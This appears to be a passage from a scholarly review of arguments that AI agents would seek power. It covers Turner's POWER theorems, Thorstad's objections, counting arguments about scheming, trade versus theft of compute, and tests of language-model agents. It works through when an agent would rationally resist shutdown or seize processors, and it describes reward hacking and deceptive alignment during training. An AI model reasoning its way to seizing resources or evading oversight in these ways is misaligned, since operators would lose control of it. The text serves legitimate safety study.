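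The measure can exaggerate what an agent can do. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version for limited agents, which averages over the best policies the agent knows about. Under that version, the possibility of controlling the grid adds to an agent's power only once the agent has some idea of how to gain control.

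### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems describe what most agents would do by taking any reward function and shuffling it, so that the same numbers go to different states. The set of all shuffled versions is called an orbit. An action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour it as favour the alternative. This method avoids Gallow's independence assumption, but it gives every shuffled version equal weight.

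Suppose the agent can go left or right, and that the options on the right include a relabelled copy of every option on the left, plus others. Whenever a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours going right. So going right is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit, however patient the agent is. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" finds that keeping options open in this way tends to be optimal and to lead to higher POWER. This can be benign, as when a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase immediately because a broken vase would leave it with fewer options.

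Exact copies are rare outside simple models. Another of their theorems needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents patient enough to care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any particular state where it could stay forever. It may still pass through most of these states, as when a robot stops in the middle of a room and then moves on. But it can't leave shutdown, so the authors conclude that very patient agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, the same theorem implies that avoiding the ghost is better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

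The action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal, even for a very patient agent. The paper gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. A corridor of three rooms gives the same figures. The agent enters at the first or second room, and can then stay where it is or move one room forward, but never back. Entering at the first room keeps all three available. But this delays an agent that likes one of the other two best, so two agents in three enter at the second. Gathering general-purpose resources can likewise delay an agent that already has what its task requires.

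"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" contains no theorem about gathering resources. Its model has no other agents and nothing equivalent to money or electricity. Extrapolating from its results, the paper conjectures that very patient agents will gain power "by accumulating resources—to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." It adds that nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

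### Three quarters avoid shutdown

A small example shows how the counting works. Suppose the agent must choose one of four permanent end states: shutdown, proving theorems, designing molecules or repairing software. It ranks them from best to worst and picks the best. Shutdown comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, so if all rankings are equally likely, the agent has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown.

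Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. His 2026 paper focuses on Turner and colleagues and makes three objections, all of which apply to the example.

Thorstad calls one of them premise shifting. The catastrophic pursuit claim is about disempowering humanity, but three quarters of these agents only avoid being switched off, and none of them acquires anything. He thinks resistance to shutdown is poor evidence that a machine would try to take over, and that it matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, as an answer to people who say that we could switch off a machine that was trying to do so.

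He considers two ways to argue from avoiding shutdown to acquiring resources. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take everything it can, partly so that people can't use those resources against it. But getting rid of people could also close off options, as Gallow argues, and an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that an agent with more POWER is already dangerous. But POWER means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

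The objection is right about expansion but less convincing about control. An agent that resists shutdown, like Russell's coffee robot, takes control without acquiring anything, and Turner and colleagues' results are relevant to that case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result about resources. Someone could combine the two to argue that an agent avoids shutdown and then acquires resources whenever doing so yields more than it uses up, but that argument would depend on both sets of assumptions.

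### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that if the theorems describe a real danger, it is absurdly easy to solve. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might only count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so by the same theorems most reward functions favour entering it.

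If nine dream states replace shutdown in the example and the three kinds of work remain, the agent ranks twelve end states. A dream state comes first in nine out of every twelve rankings, so three quarters of agents choose to end in one.

| What the agent can choose | Rankings in which it keeps working |
|---|---|
| Shutdown or three kinds of work | 3/4 |
| Nine dream states or three kinds of work | 1/4 |
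| Nine dream states that it values alike, or three kinds of work | 3/4 |

A defender could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers have a simple substitute for an off switch. Or the defender could say that a clever agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, so the nine dream states amount to one, as in the last row. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the method, because we can then conclude nothing from the number of states until we know which differences between them matter to the agent.

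The same problem arises without Dreamland. Suppose each state's description includes a record of every command the agent has issued, and that after shutdown the agent can still issue commands, which have no effect. Shutdown then leads to as many different histories as staying on does. If the rewards for those histories are independent, the agent has just as much POWER after shutdown as it would by staying on, even though the record changes only how the model describes the world.

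The best reply is to count only differences that a goal could plausibly depend on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does something like this in part of its analysis of a video game, where the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end and not on every detail of the screen. By that standard, a thousand ways of counting sheep are one outcome, while a proof and a molecule are still two. This way of counting is sensible, and the first result in the table holds under it. But it requires an assumption about what agents care about, and the dispute between Gallow and his critics also came down to such an assumption.

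### Counting goals and predicting one agent

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the possible shuffles would favour a crime. But having these extra options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a shuffle.

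Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that counting every shuffle equally is a choice, that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They answer that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That could well be true, but counting shuffles doesn't establish it. Suppose training makes it 95% likely that an agent ranks shutdown first when its operators ask for it. Then 5% of agents avoid shutdown, however many alternatives they have.

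So a defender needs to connect the count to how real agents acquire their behavior. Two later papers try to do this.

Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to other outcomes if every setting that makes it choose shutdown can be rearranged into settings that make it choose something else. If each shutdown setting has n such rearrangements, and no two share any, then at least n times as many settings make the procedure avoid shutdown as make it choose shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, the game can end in death, a cherry or an apple. An agent that values these at 10, 5 and 0 chooses death, but swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes it choose that fruit, so twice as many settings lead to survival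 as to death.

The theorem covers far more than perfect planners, including a simple learner that tries each action and then repeats the one that seems best, and a procedure that picks an ending at random. The random procedure survives two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power even though it isn't seeking anything. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes are common across settings, whatever the reason, and inferring a motive requires other evidence. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that makes the same choice under every setting, such as one that always accepts shutdown.

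The paper also connects an agent's capability to how easily a change of reward can redirect it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room. It never discovers the rewards in other rooms, so changing them can't change what it does. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores better, can reach the other rooms, so a change of reward can send it there. The paper speculates that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and that this is part of what makes them useful. A company, for example, wants an agent that it can redirect from work on theorems to work on molecules. In 2022, the paper judged that existing agents trained by reward were harmless in this respect only because they couldn't learn anything as complicated as keeping themselves switched on against their designers'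 wishes.

This is a good reason to expect the range of possible behaviours to grow with skill, but it gives less reason to expect training to select any particular one. This flexibility would let a badly chosen reward produce an agent that resists shutdown, but it would also let a well-chosen reward produce an agent that accepts it. The paper acknowledges that its results are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests.

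### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training. A program that learns to run to the end could therefore have the goal of reaching the coin or of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

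Training leaves the rewards for unvisited states undetermined, so a goal stays compatible with training when those rewards are shuffled. Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose a training-compatible goal favours shutdown. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives another compatible goal, which favours carrying on. If n states can take part in such swaps, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is three quarters with three states, as in the ranking example, and 99% with ninety-nine.

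Patience also matters, because a state can take part only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent reaches the state on its tenth step and then stays, the total is about 3.9 with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.004 with a factor of 0.5. So the less patient agent has fewer ways of being drawn away from shutdown.

The result answers part of Thorstad's objection because it excludes every goal that conflicts with what the agent did in training. But it assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training is equally likely to produce any of the remaining goals. The paper lists both assumptions as simplifications that need further study. Thorstad could object that the second repeats, for a smaller set of goals, the assumption he rejected. For example, people who watch a program run to the end of a level would think some of the goals compatible with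 that behavior are more likely than others.

Developers could change some of the other conditions that the theorem assumes. Rewards in the model are never negative. If the agent received a small negative reward at every step it ran, shutdown would become more attractive because it would stop the losses. The model also assumes that the agent has never experienced shutdown and that it can reach nothing familiar from the new situation. If developers routinely shut an agent down during training and rewarded it for cooperating, they would rule out many of the goals that the theorem counts. This might not be enough, because the agent could learn to accept shutdown only in situations that resemble training. Whether it does depends on how training generalises in the particular system, which can't be determined by counting compatible goals.

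*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a defence that doesn't depend on counting. It argues that an agent with a harmful goal and a good understanding of its situation would behave well whenever it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn high reward, which would strengthen the harmful goal. After deployment, the agent would seek power more openly. If this is right, training may favour harmful goals even if they are rare. The argument assumes that the agent already has a harmful goal and can tell when people are watching, and both assumptions need to be tested by experiment.

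### Counting arguments about training

The same dispute arose in 2024 over scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. A report by Carlsmith had discussed an argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are many more possible schemers than possible systems that don't scheme. According to this argument, almost any goal would give a schemer reason to behave well during training, whereas a system that isn't scheming must have one of the few goals its developers would approve of. Belrose and Pope (2024) tried to debunk this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

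They object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks don't work. Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs of cats and dogs and now sees ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label them, and only one is correct. All 1,024 are consistent with labelling every training photograph correctly, so if each were equally likely, the network would get all ten new ones right about once in a thousand attempts. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others. The number of solutions that fit the data is therefore a poor guide to which one a network will learn.

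One reply is that networks generalise well today because researchers worked hard to make them do so. Before anyone knew how, it would have been reasonable to expect failure, and nobody has yet shown how to prevent scheming. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it implies that the count is only a starting point, to be given up once we know something about training. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, includes the same condition when it states generally that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Language models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, so there are some reasons to expect the Ys. It is unclear how strong these reasons are, and even some people who worry about scheming regard the strict version of the counting argument as very weak.

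Alexander Turner, whose theorems did the most to make this style of argument respectable, has become one of its critics. By 2022 he was arguing, including in a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, that reward is better understood as a signal that reshapes a network than as a goal the network learns. If he is right, a theorem about agents that maximise reward may not describe trained agents at all. He has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and said he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He still thinks better of the work on retargetability, which he believes has a chance of applying to realistic systems.

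In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. But he still worries about people building agents out of such models and instructing them to carry out large projects. A company that tells an agent to solve as many problems as it can would be doing this.

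## Whether resources would be bought or taken

If a company tells an agent to solve as many problems as it can, the agent has a reason to want more compute, but most ways of getting compute are ordinary. The agent could ask the company for more processors, or do paid work and use the money to rent or buy some. It has a reason to steal processors only if stealing would serve its goal better than all of these options.

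The easiest way for an agent to get more compute is to ask for it, and this will often work. Suppose each solved problem is worth $100 to the company and takes $60 of compute. The company gains $40 each time, so it has its own reason to keep adding processors. If the remaining problems get harder and each takes $150 of compute, the company will stop, but an agent whose goal is to solve as many problems as possible would still have reason to continue. They disagree only about compute that the company doesn't think is worth buying.

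### The argument for trade

Critics of the takeover argument say it overlooks lawful ways of getting resources. People want food, housing and money, and most of them get these by working and paying, because that is usually less trouble than theft. They do this even though they don't all share the same goals, which is why criminal law is needed. On this view, the law is a compromise that lets agents with conflicting goals pursue them without fighting, and an agent with strange goals could accept it for the same reason as everyone else.

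Force also has drawbacks that trade avoids. Fighting uses up resources, and an agent that loses may lose everything. A takeover attempt also gives everyone else a motive to resist, including other AI agents whose goals would suffer. The critics add that if living among powerful agents with different values were enough to make violent takeover worthwhile, people would have attempted it far more often than they have.

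Crawford (2023), in an essay on power-seeking AI, makes an economic version of the argument. Arbital's button-pressing machine would use up another star to become slightly more certain of success, which Crawford calls a spectacularly bad return on investment. Companies want systems that understand returns, and even a real paperclip factory would aim to make a profit, so it wouldn't flood the market with paperclips. Crawford also compares AI agents to people who are hired to serve someone else's interests but serve their own instead. Lawyers over-bill and politicians take bribes, but they don't usually try to take over the world. He thinks an innocuous goal would lead to dangerous power-seeking only under extreme pressure to optimise.

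The point about returns depends on which losses the agent counts. A company that paid for the machine's fortress would object to the expense, but a machine that cares only about its button wouldn't count the star as a loss. An agent that understands returns may also be dishonest, since an unnoticed theft yields a high return. The over-billing lawyer already takes money instead of earning it, and Crawford expects intelligent systems to skirt rules and deceive people for advantage. His comparison is therefore good evidence against a takeover but poor evidence against small thefts of compute.

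### What trade depends on

Economists have long argued that a party that is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, but they assume that each side keeps what it owns until it agrees to sell. Suppose a town produces 100 units of electricity, each of which would let the agent solve one problem. The town keeps 20 units for its homes and hospital and sells the agent the other 80, at a price that takes the agent as much work to earn as solving 20 problems. If the agent took all the electricity instead, it would avoid paying and get the last 20 units, a gain worth 40 problems. Taking it is worthwhile if that gain exceeds the combined effort, risk and loss of anything else the town would have sold. If the town can't resist, the effort and risk are small, and its main protection is the value of whatever else it would sell.

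The extinction of the Neanderthals, which some people cite here, is a reason to doubt that the costs of conflict always protect the weaker side. Modern humans also faced costs when they fought, could have traded instead, and often fought one another, yet the Neanderthals died out, perhaps largely because of modern humans. But this is only one case, and the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is weak, so it doesn't show that a more capable population will normally wipe out a less capable one.

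Trade also requires that the agent can own things. AI systems generally can't hold property or sign contracts in their own name, so whatever an agent earns belongs to the people who run it. Paid work gets the agent more compute only if those people choose to spend the money on it, so earning compute is much the same as asking for it. Some supporters of the trade argument suggest that AI agents could campaign for the right to own and sell their labour. Having that right would make honest work more attractive relative to theft, for much the same reason Sharadin gives for extending a basic income to AI agents.

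An agent that rents processors may lose them if the supplier cancels the lease. Suppose it would solve 1,500 problems over the full lease, but there is a 20% chance that the supplier will cut it off halfway through. Its expected total is then 1,350. This gives the agent a reason to want something more secure than a lease, but stolen machines are usually less secure, because the owner wants them back and can call the police. The risk of losing access favours theft only if the agent can stop anyone from recovering the machines.

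Lawful trade can also give an AI agent control. An agent that earns more than everyone else could eventually buy the power stations and decide who gets electricity, just as it could if it had seized them. Some supporters of the trade argument accept this and don't think it would be very bad, at least if the AI systems were sentient and led full lives. Others worry that agents that owned nearly everything could use legal means to reduce people's rights and leave them with very little. The trade argument is therefore a reason to expect less theft and violence, but it gives little reason to expect that people would stay in control.

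### When seizing power would be rational

Carlsmith's 2021 report relied heavily on the usefulness of power. He has since explained in more detail when an agent would rationally choose to seek it, and concedes that the report paid too little attention to the trade-offs. He mainly considers an attempt to take over the world, but says his framework also applies to smaller acts, such as resisting shutdown or seizing some resources.

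An agent's incentives matter only if it meets several conditions. It must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It must also consider the plan in question. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would be profitable. Finally, the agent must care about some result in the world for long enough to seize power and then use it.

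If it meets these conditions, its choice depends on five quantities:

- B, the value of its best alternative to seizing power
- T, the value of the situation it would be in if it succeeded
- I, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- F, the value of trying and failing
- p, its chance of success

Carlsmith presents these as factors to weigh, not as a formula. For an agent that maximises expected utility, they can be combined roughly like this:

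seize power if p × (T − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

If failure would leave the agent with nothing, F is zero and the chance of success has to be greater than B / (T − I).

Suppose a weak problem-solving agent, in a world with many other agents, companies and police forces, can solve 1,500 problems on rented processors. Breaking into a data centre instead would save the rent and let it solve 1,600, but if anyone caught it, the operators would switch it off before it solved any. It dislikes breaking in about as much as solving 50 fewer problems. It should therefore break in only if its chance of success is above 97%, which is unlikely with so many others watching.

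An agent might be so strong that it has a 99% chance of seizing most of the world's processors. It would solve a million problems with them, compared with 100,000 by lawful means.

| Agent | Best lawful plan (B) | Successful seizure (T) | Dislike of the means (I) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, can rent | 1,500 | 1,600 | 50 | 97% |
| Weak, nobody will rent to it | 1,000 | 1,600 | 50 | 65% |
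| Strong | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 10% |
| Strong, with a serious scruple | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20% |
| Strong, lawful plan almost as good | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 99.9% |

The weak agent's lease does more than its scruple to deter it from taking the processors. Without the scruple, it would still need a 94% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, but without the lease it would need only 65%. The strong agent would take the processors unless it disliked doing so as much as losing about 900,000 problems. The equally strong agent in the last row leaves them alone because it can get nearly everything it wants lawfully. An agent could be in that position because its goal is bounded or because it has a generous enough supply of compute.

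Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the agent can ignore the consequences of failure, and even a tiny gain is enough reason to take over. If it has many possible routes, it can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out, as Arbital argues in its discussion of patches. If success is less certain or there are fewer routes, whether the agent would try to take over depends on details of its motives that the classic argument leaves out.

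How much an agent would gain from a takeover also depends on how it could take over. In Carlsmith's example, someone could conquer a peaceful kingdom only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An agent that seized a city's grid by cutting off the electricity company might likewise end up with a grid that nobody maintains. If it needed help from other AI agents, it would have to share what it gained with agents that want different things.

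As in the outage example, greater ability doesn't change the decision by itself, because it makes lawful work more productive too. If the weak agent becomes ten times faster, it can solve 15,000 problems on rented machines or 16,000 on stolen ones. The chance of success it needs to prefer theft falls only from 97% to 94%, and it falls at all only because the agent's scruple is still worth just 50 problems. A large increase in its chance of getting away with the theft could change the decision. The decision therefore depends on whether agents become better at evading and overpowering people faster than people become better at stopping them. Supporters of trade expect the law to adapt as AI systems take on roles within it, which is more plausible if AI systems improve gradually.

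### Scruples and misalignment

The scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank are an example of the quantity I. Other values can also make the lawful plan better. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with his family and make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain but would keep him away from home for a month, so he doesn't do it, even if he has no moral objection to world conquest.

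A common answer is that alignment will fail, so AI agents will lack the right values. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. It assumes that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that these agents would pursue some things so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires a much worse failure, and he describes two. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about whether people lose control. In "rapid swamping", the agent may care about this, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount would outweigh the harm of people losing control.

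Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. Developers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems, and he thinks that models trained on a large share of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

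The exchange shows that the model can explain why the plan is wrong. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do during a long task when nobody asks, because being able to explain why an act is wrong doesn't prevent someone from doing it. Embezzlers, for example, can usually explain why embezzlement is wrong. The question was also easy, because giving people cancer is obviously harmful, whereas borrowing a stranger's idle processors overnight might not seem so bad.

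The best answer to Thorstad is that gains can swamp an agent's scruples without a dramatic failure in training. The strong agent in the table gives its scruple against seizing the processors as much weight as half a million solved problems, and it seizes them anyway. If an agent's goal is open-ended and its scruples have a fixed weight, a large enough gain will outweigh them. Most people are less exposed to this because a second billion dollars adds little to their lives, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal may value the millionth solution as much as the first.

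Thorstad could reply that scruples need not have a fixed weight. Many people would refuse to commit murder whatever they were offered, and developers could try to train AI agents to refuse likewise. This would prevent swamping if the agent recognised every harmful plan as one it had to refuse. His criticism therefore still counts against the claim that most capable agents would go this far. But if an agent were strong enough to overpower everyone, a single one could do the harm, so the risk would remain even if most agents held back.

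Svarc makes a similar objection in *Defending Alignment* by comparing AI systems to nation-states. States have long-term goals that conflict with many people's, and Svarc says that anyone who expects states to destroy humanity should explain how it would happen. The comparison works well for the weak agent, since companies and police would restrain it much as states restrain one another. It is less reassuring about the strong agent, because states have often taken land from peoples who couldn't defend it.

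### When one agent's gain is another's loss

One agent can gain power without another losing it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would agree to any other toppings one of them suggested. Because they defer to one another, each can get any pizza they like, so in Tarsney's sense they all have absolute power over the order at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could have the power to get their choice only if the others lacked the power to prevent it.

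An agent can use electricity without depriving anyone only if there is spare supply. If a grid can deliver 100 megawatts and people use 80, the agent can use another 10 without leaving anyone short. If a storm cuts the supply to 70, every megawatt the agent uses deprives someone else of one. Processors are also limited in the short run, but manufacturers can make more if buyers will pay. Trade is therefore easiest for resources whose supply can grow, while an agent would be most tempted to seize those that are fixed in supply and urgently needed.

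The power to switch the agent off can't grow in this way. The operators either can stop the agent against its will or they can't, so the agent can make itself more secure from them only by reducing their control. An agent that accepts their decisions has no conflict with them. An agent that rejects their decisions can't buy the off switch on the open market, but it could try to persuade the operators to give it up.

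In an OpenAI experiment, AI players learned to play hide-and-seek over many millions of games. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Carlsmith's 2021 report cites this as evidence that AI systems discover that acquiring resources is useful. Crawford points out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers started using them. Controlling the ramps was useful to the hiders because their opponents could use them, so the experiment is good evidence about contests but poor evidence about an agent with no opponent, such as one fetching coffee. Crawford concedes that a more intelligent player might have locked the ramps away before anyone used them.

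Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, make a related distinction between two kinds of power. An agent has the first if it controls resources that matter to humanity, as a president or the head of a large company does. It has the second, which they call robustness, if it is well placed to achieve its goal whatever happens. A traveller with money for a taxi is more robust than one who will be stranded if the bus to the airport breaks down, but the money gives her no control over the other passengers. They argue that capable agents will seek robustness, and that whether this leads them to control shared resources depends on their goals and abilities.

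One of Levinstein and Rushing's examples is a mathematician who, like Gallow, would gladly have more money but might not give up a large part of her life to get it. An AI agent with no body might want people around to trade with, since they could do physical work for it. But if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a material they also needed, takeover might be its best plan. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

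They also suggest that an AI that wanted to calculate the digits of pi might not seize chip factories, because it could do better by maintaining an economy that can produce chips, improve them and recover from disasters. A factory is useless without suppliers and engineers, so the AI would have a good reason not to wreck the economy. But protecting a whole economy from every danger could require far more control than seizing one factory. For example, the AI might want to influence elections, prevent wars or block laws that restrict computing.

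### How companies treat the suppliers they depend on

Companies face a similar choice between buying what they need and controlling whoever supplies it. Resource dependence theory, set out in Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, is about how they choose. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace the theory's idea of power to a 1962 article by Emerson. One party has power over another if it controls something that the other values and can't get elsewhere. Two parties can have this power over each other. General Motors needed Fisher Body because few others could make enough car bodies, and Fisher needed General Motors because it bought most of Fisher's output.

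Davis and Cobb summarize the theory as advice to managers to choose the least constraining arrangement that still reduces their dependence. The simplest is to find another supplier. If that isn't enough, a company can join a trade association, form an alliance or joint venture, or offer the supplier a seat on its board. Buying the supplier outright is the most constraining option. For the problem-solving agent, the equivalents would range from signing a second electricity contract to owning a power station, and under the theory it would have no reason to start with the power station.

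Companies also try to change the rules. *Resource Dependence Theory: A Review* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) includes political action among the main ways of reducing dependence. Davis and Cobb describe a Michigan real estate company that faced an unwanted takeover bid and persuaded the state legislature to pass a law preventing it. Companies can influence the laws that restrain them, and an AI agent could try to do the same.

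The early evidence for the theory has weaknesses. Pfeffer and Salancik found that mergers were more common between industries that traded heavily with each other, but a pattern among industries need not hold for individual companies. They also reported that competitors in concentrated industries were more likely to share board members. American law has banned this since 1914, and Davis and Cobb say there were no true cases. The apparent cases probably came from industry categories so broad that they grouped perfume makers with drug companies. By the 1990s, many large companies were selling off divisions and outsourcing work, which gave them less direct control over production. Some critics call the theory more of an appealing metaphor than a basis for testable research, and *More than a Metaphor* (Wry and colleagues, 2013) finds some support for this criticism in how researchers have used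 the theory.

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) is the best summary of the evidence. This meta-analysis, which combines the results of 147 studies, found that companies that depend more on others form more alliances, joint ventures, board ties and mergers, and bring more production in-house. But the effects are small, with average correlations with dependence ranging from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for board ties. Even a correlation of 0.17 means that dependence accounts for only about 3% of the variation between companies.

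Control also seems to give a company less freedom than its managers might hope. Drees and Heugens estimated how each arrangement relates to a company's autonomy, or its freedom to make decisions without outside interference, after adjusting for factors such as the company's size and age.

| Arrangement | Estimated link with autonomy |
|---|---|
| Alliances | 0.21 |
| Shared board members | 0.19 |
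| Bringing production in-house | 0.04 |
| Joint ventures | None detected |
| Mergers and acquisitions | None detected |

Owning all or part of another company shows no clear benefit. Drees and Heugens had predicted that the benefit would be weaker for these arrangements, because a merger ties up money that is hard to recover and commits the company to one supplier when it may need several. The studies show correlations, so companies with more autonomy may simply find it easier to form alliances. Even so, the results give little support to the idea of taking over a supplier to become independent.

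The law seems to affect which arrangements companies choose. After the United States introduced new merger guidelines in 1992, companies that depended on others turned more to alliances, joint ventures and shared board members. Mergers became less profitable, but the link between dependence and mergers did not change significantly, so the results are weaker than the claim in the study's abstract that companies fled from mergers. Rules can therefore make alternatives to mergers more attractive without stopping companies from seeking control.

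Some of this applies to AI agents. An agent that depends on one electricity company has the same reason to look for a second, and an agent that rents from several suppliers has less to gain from controlling any of them. But the studies cover lawful arrangements, so they don't show how often a company would steal from a supplier if it could. A company also employs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part in a theft or report it, while an AI agent might not need anyone's cooperation. A company's suppliers usually can't shut it down for good, but an agent's main supplier may also be its operator, who could.

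The companies in these studies are therefore much more like the weak agent than the strong one, because none of them could ignore the courts or overpower everyone it traded with. But even a strong agent could become dependent in new ways. If it took over a power station to avoid relying on the electricity company, it would still need fuel, spare parts and someone to do the repairs.

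## Controlled tests of language-model agents

Companies are only a rough guide to how AI agents would behave, but researchers can also test the agents directly. They give a language model a task and some tools, leave extra resources or an off switch within its reach, and count how often it takes the resources or interferes with the switch.

A test can measure capability, which is what a system can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures whether an agent is capable of copying itself to other machines, which takes money and compute. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) groups RepliBench with earlier tests of scheming and concludes that leading models can acquire resources, deploy compute and keep themselves running when researchers prompt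 or equip them to. An agent that rents a server because someone told it to has followed an instruction, which isn't evidence that agents pursue resources on their own. The ability still matters, because an agent can't pursue resources it has no way to get.

A model can also seem restrained when it is merely incapable. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer and found no power-seeking by Grok 4 Fast. But that model gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks, so it had fewer chances to misbehave than a more persistent model.

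### Agents told to make money

Some tests give the agent the job of making money. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine, which involves acquiring capital and managing stock. Each step is simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long periods. A later version runs for a simulated year, and another has several agents compete, each running one machine. According to *AutoVend* (2026), tests of this kind score an agent mainly by its business's final financial results.

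An agent that does well in such a test accumulates money, but the researchers made profit its final goal, so its success shows only that it can do what they asked. To test whether money is a convergent instrumental goal, researchers would have to give an agent a different job, such as answering customers' questions, and see whether it starts building up funds anyway. A vending test could still reveal something about the means an agent chooses, since an agent told to make a profit can trade honestly or commit fraud.

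### Questions that suggest their own answers

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether training by reward makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. No category covers simply gathering resources. The tested model only describes what it would do, and another model judges the answer.

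Some of the scenarios use leading prompts. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reproduces one in which the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the model's plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and then whether it would consider subtle approaches, so a model that suggests something underhand may only be answering the question.

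Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much the prompt's wording affects the answers. He gave the 76 scenarios to six versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, and added one of two endings to each prompt. One ending told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required transparency and forbade deception, copying and resisting shutdown. For the larger of the two instruction-tuned versions, the judge labelled 81.7% of answers convergent with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. For the other five versions, the rates were 60% to 82% with the first ending and 4% to 25% with the second.

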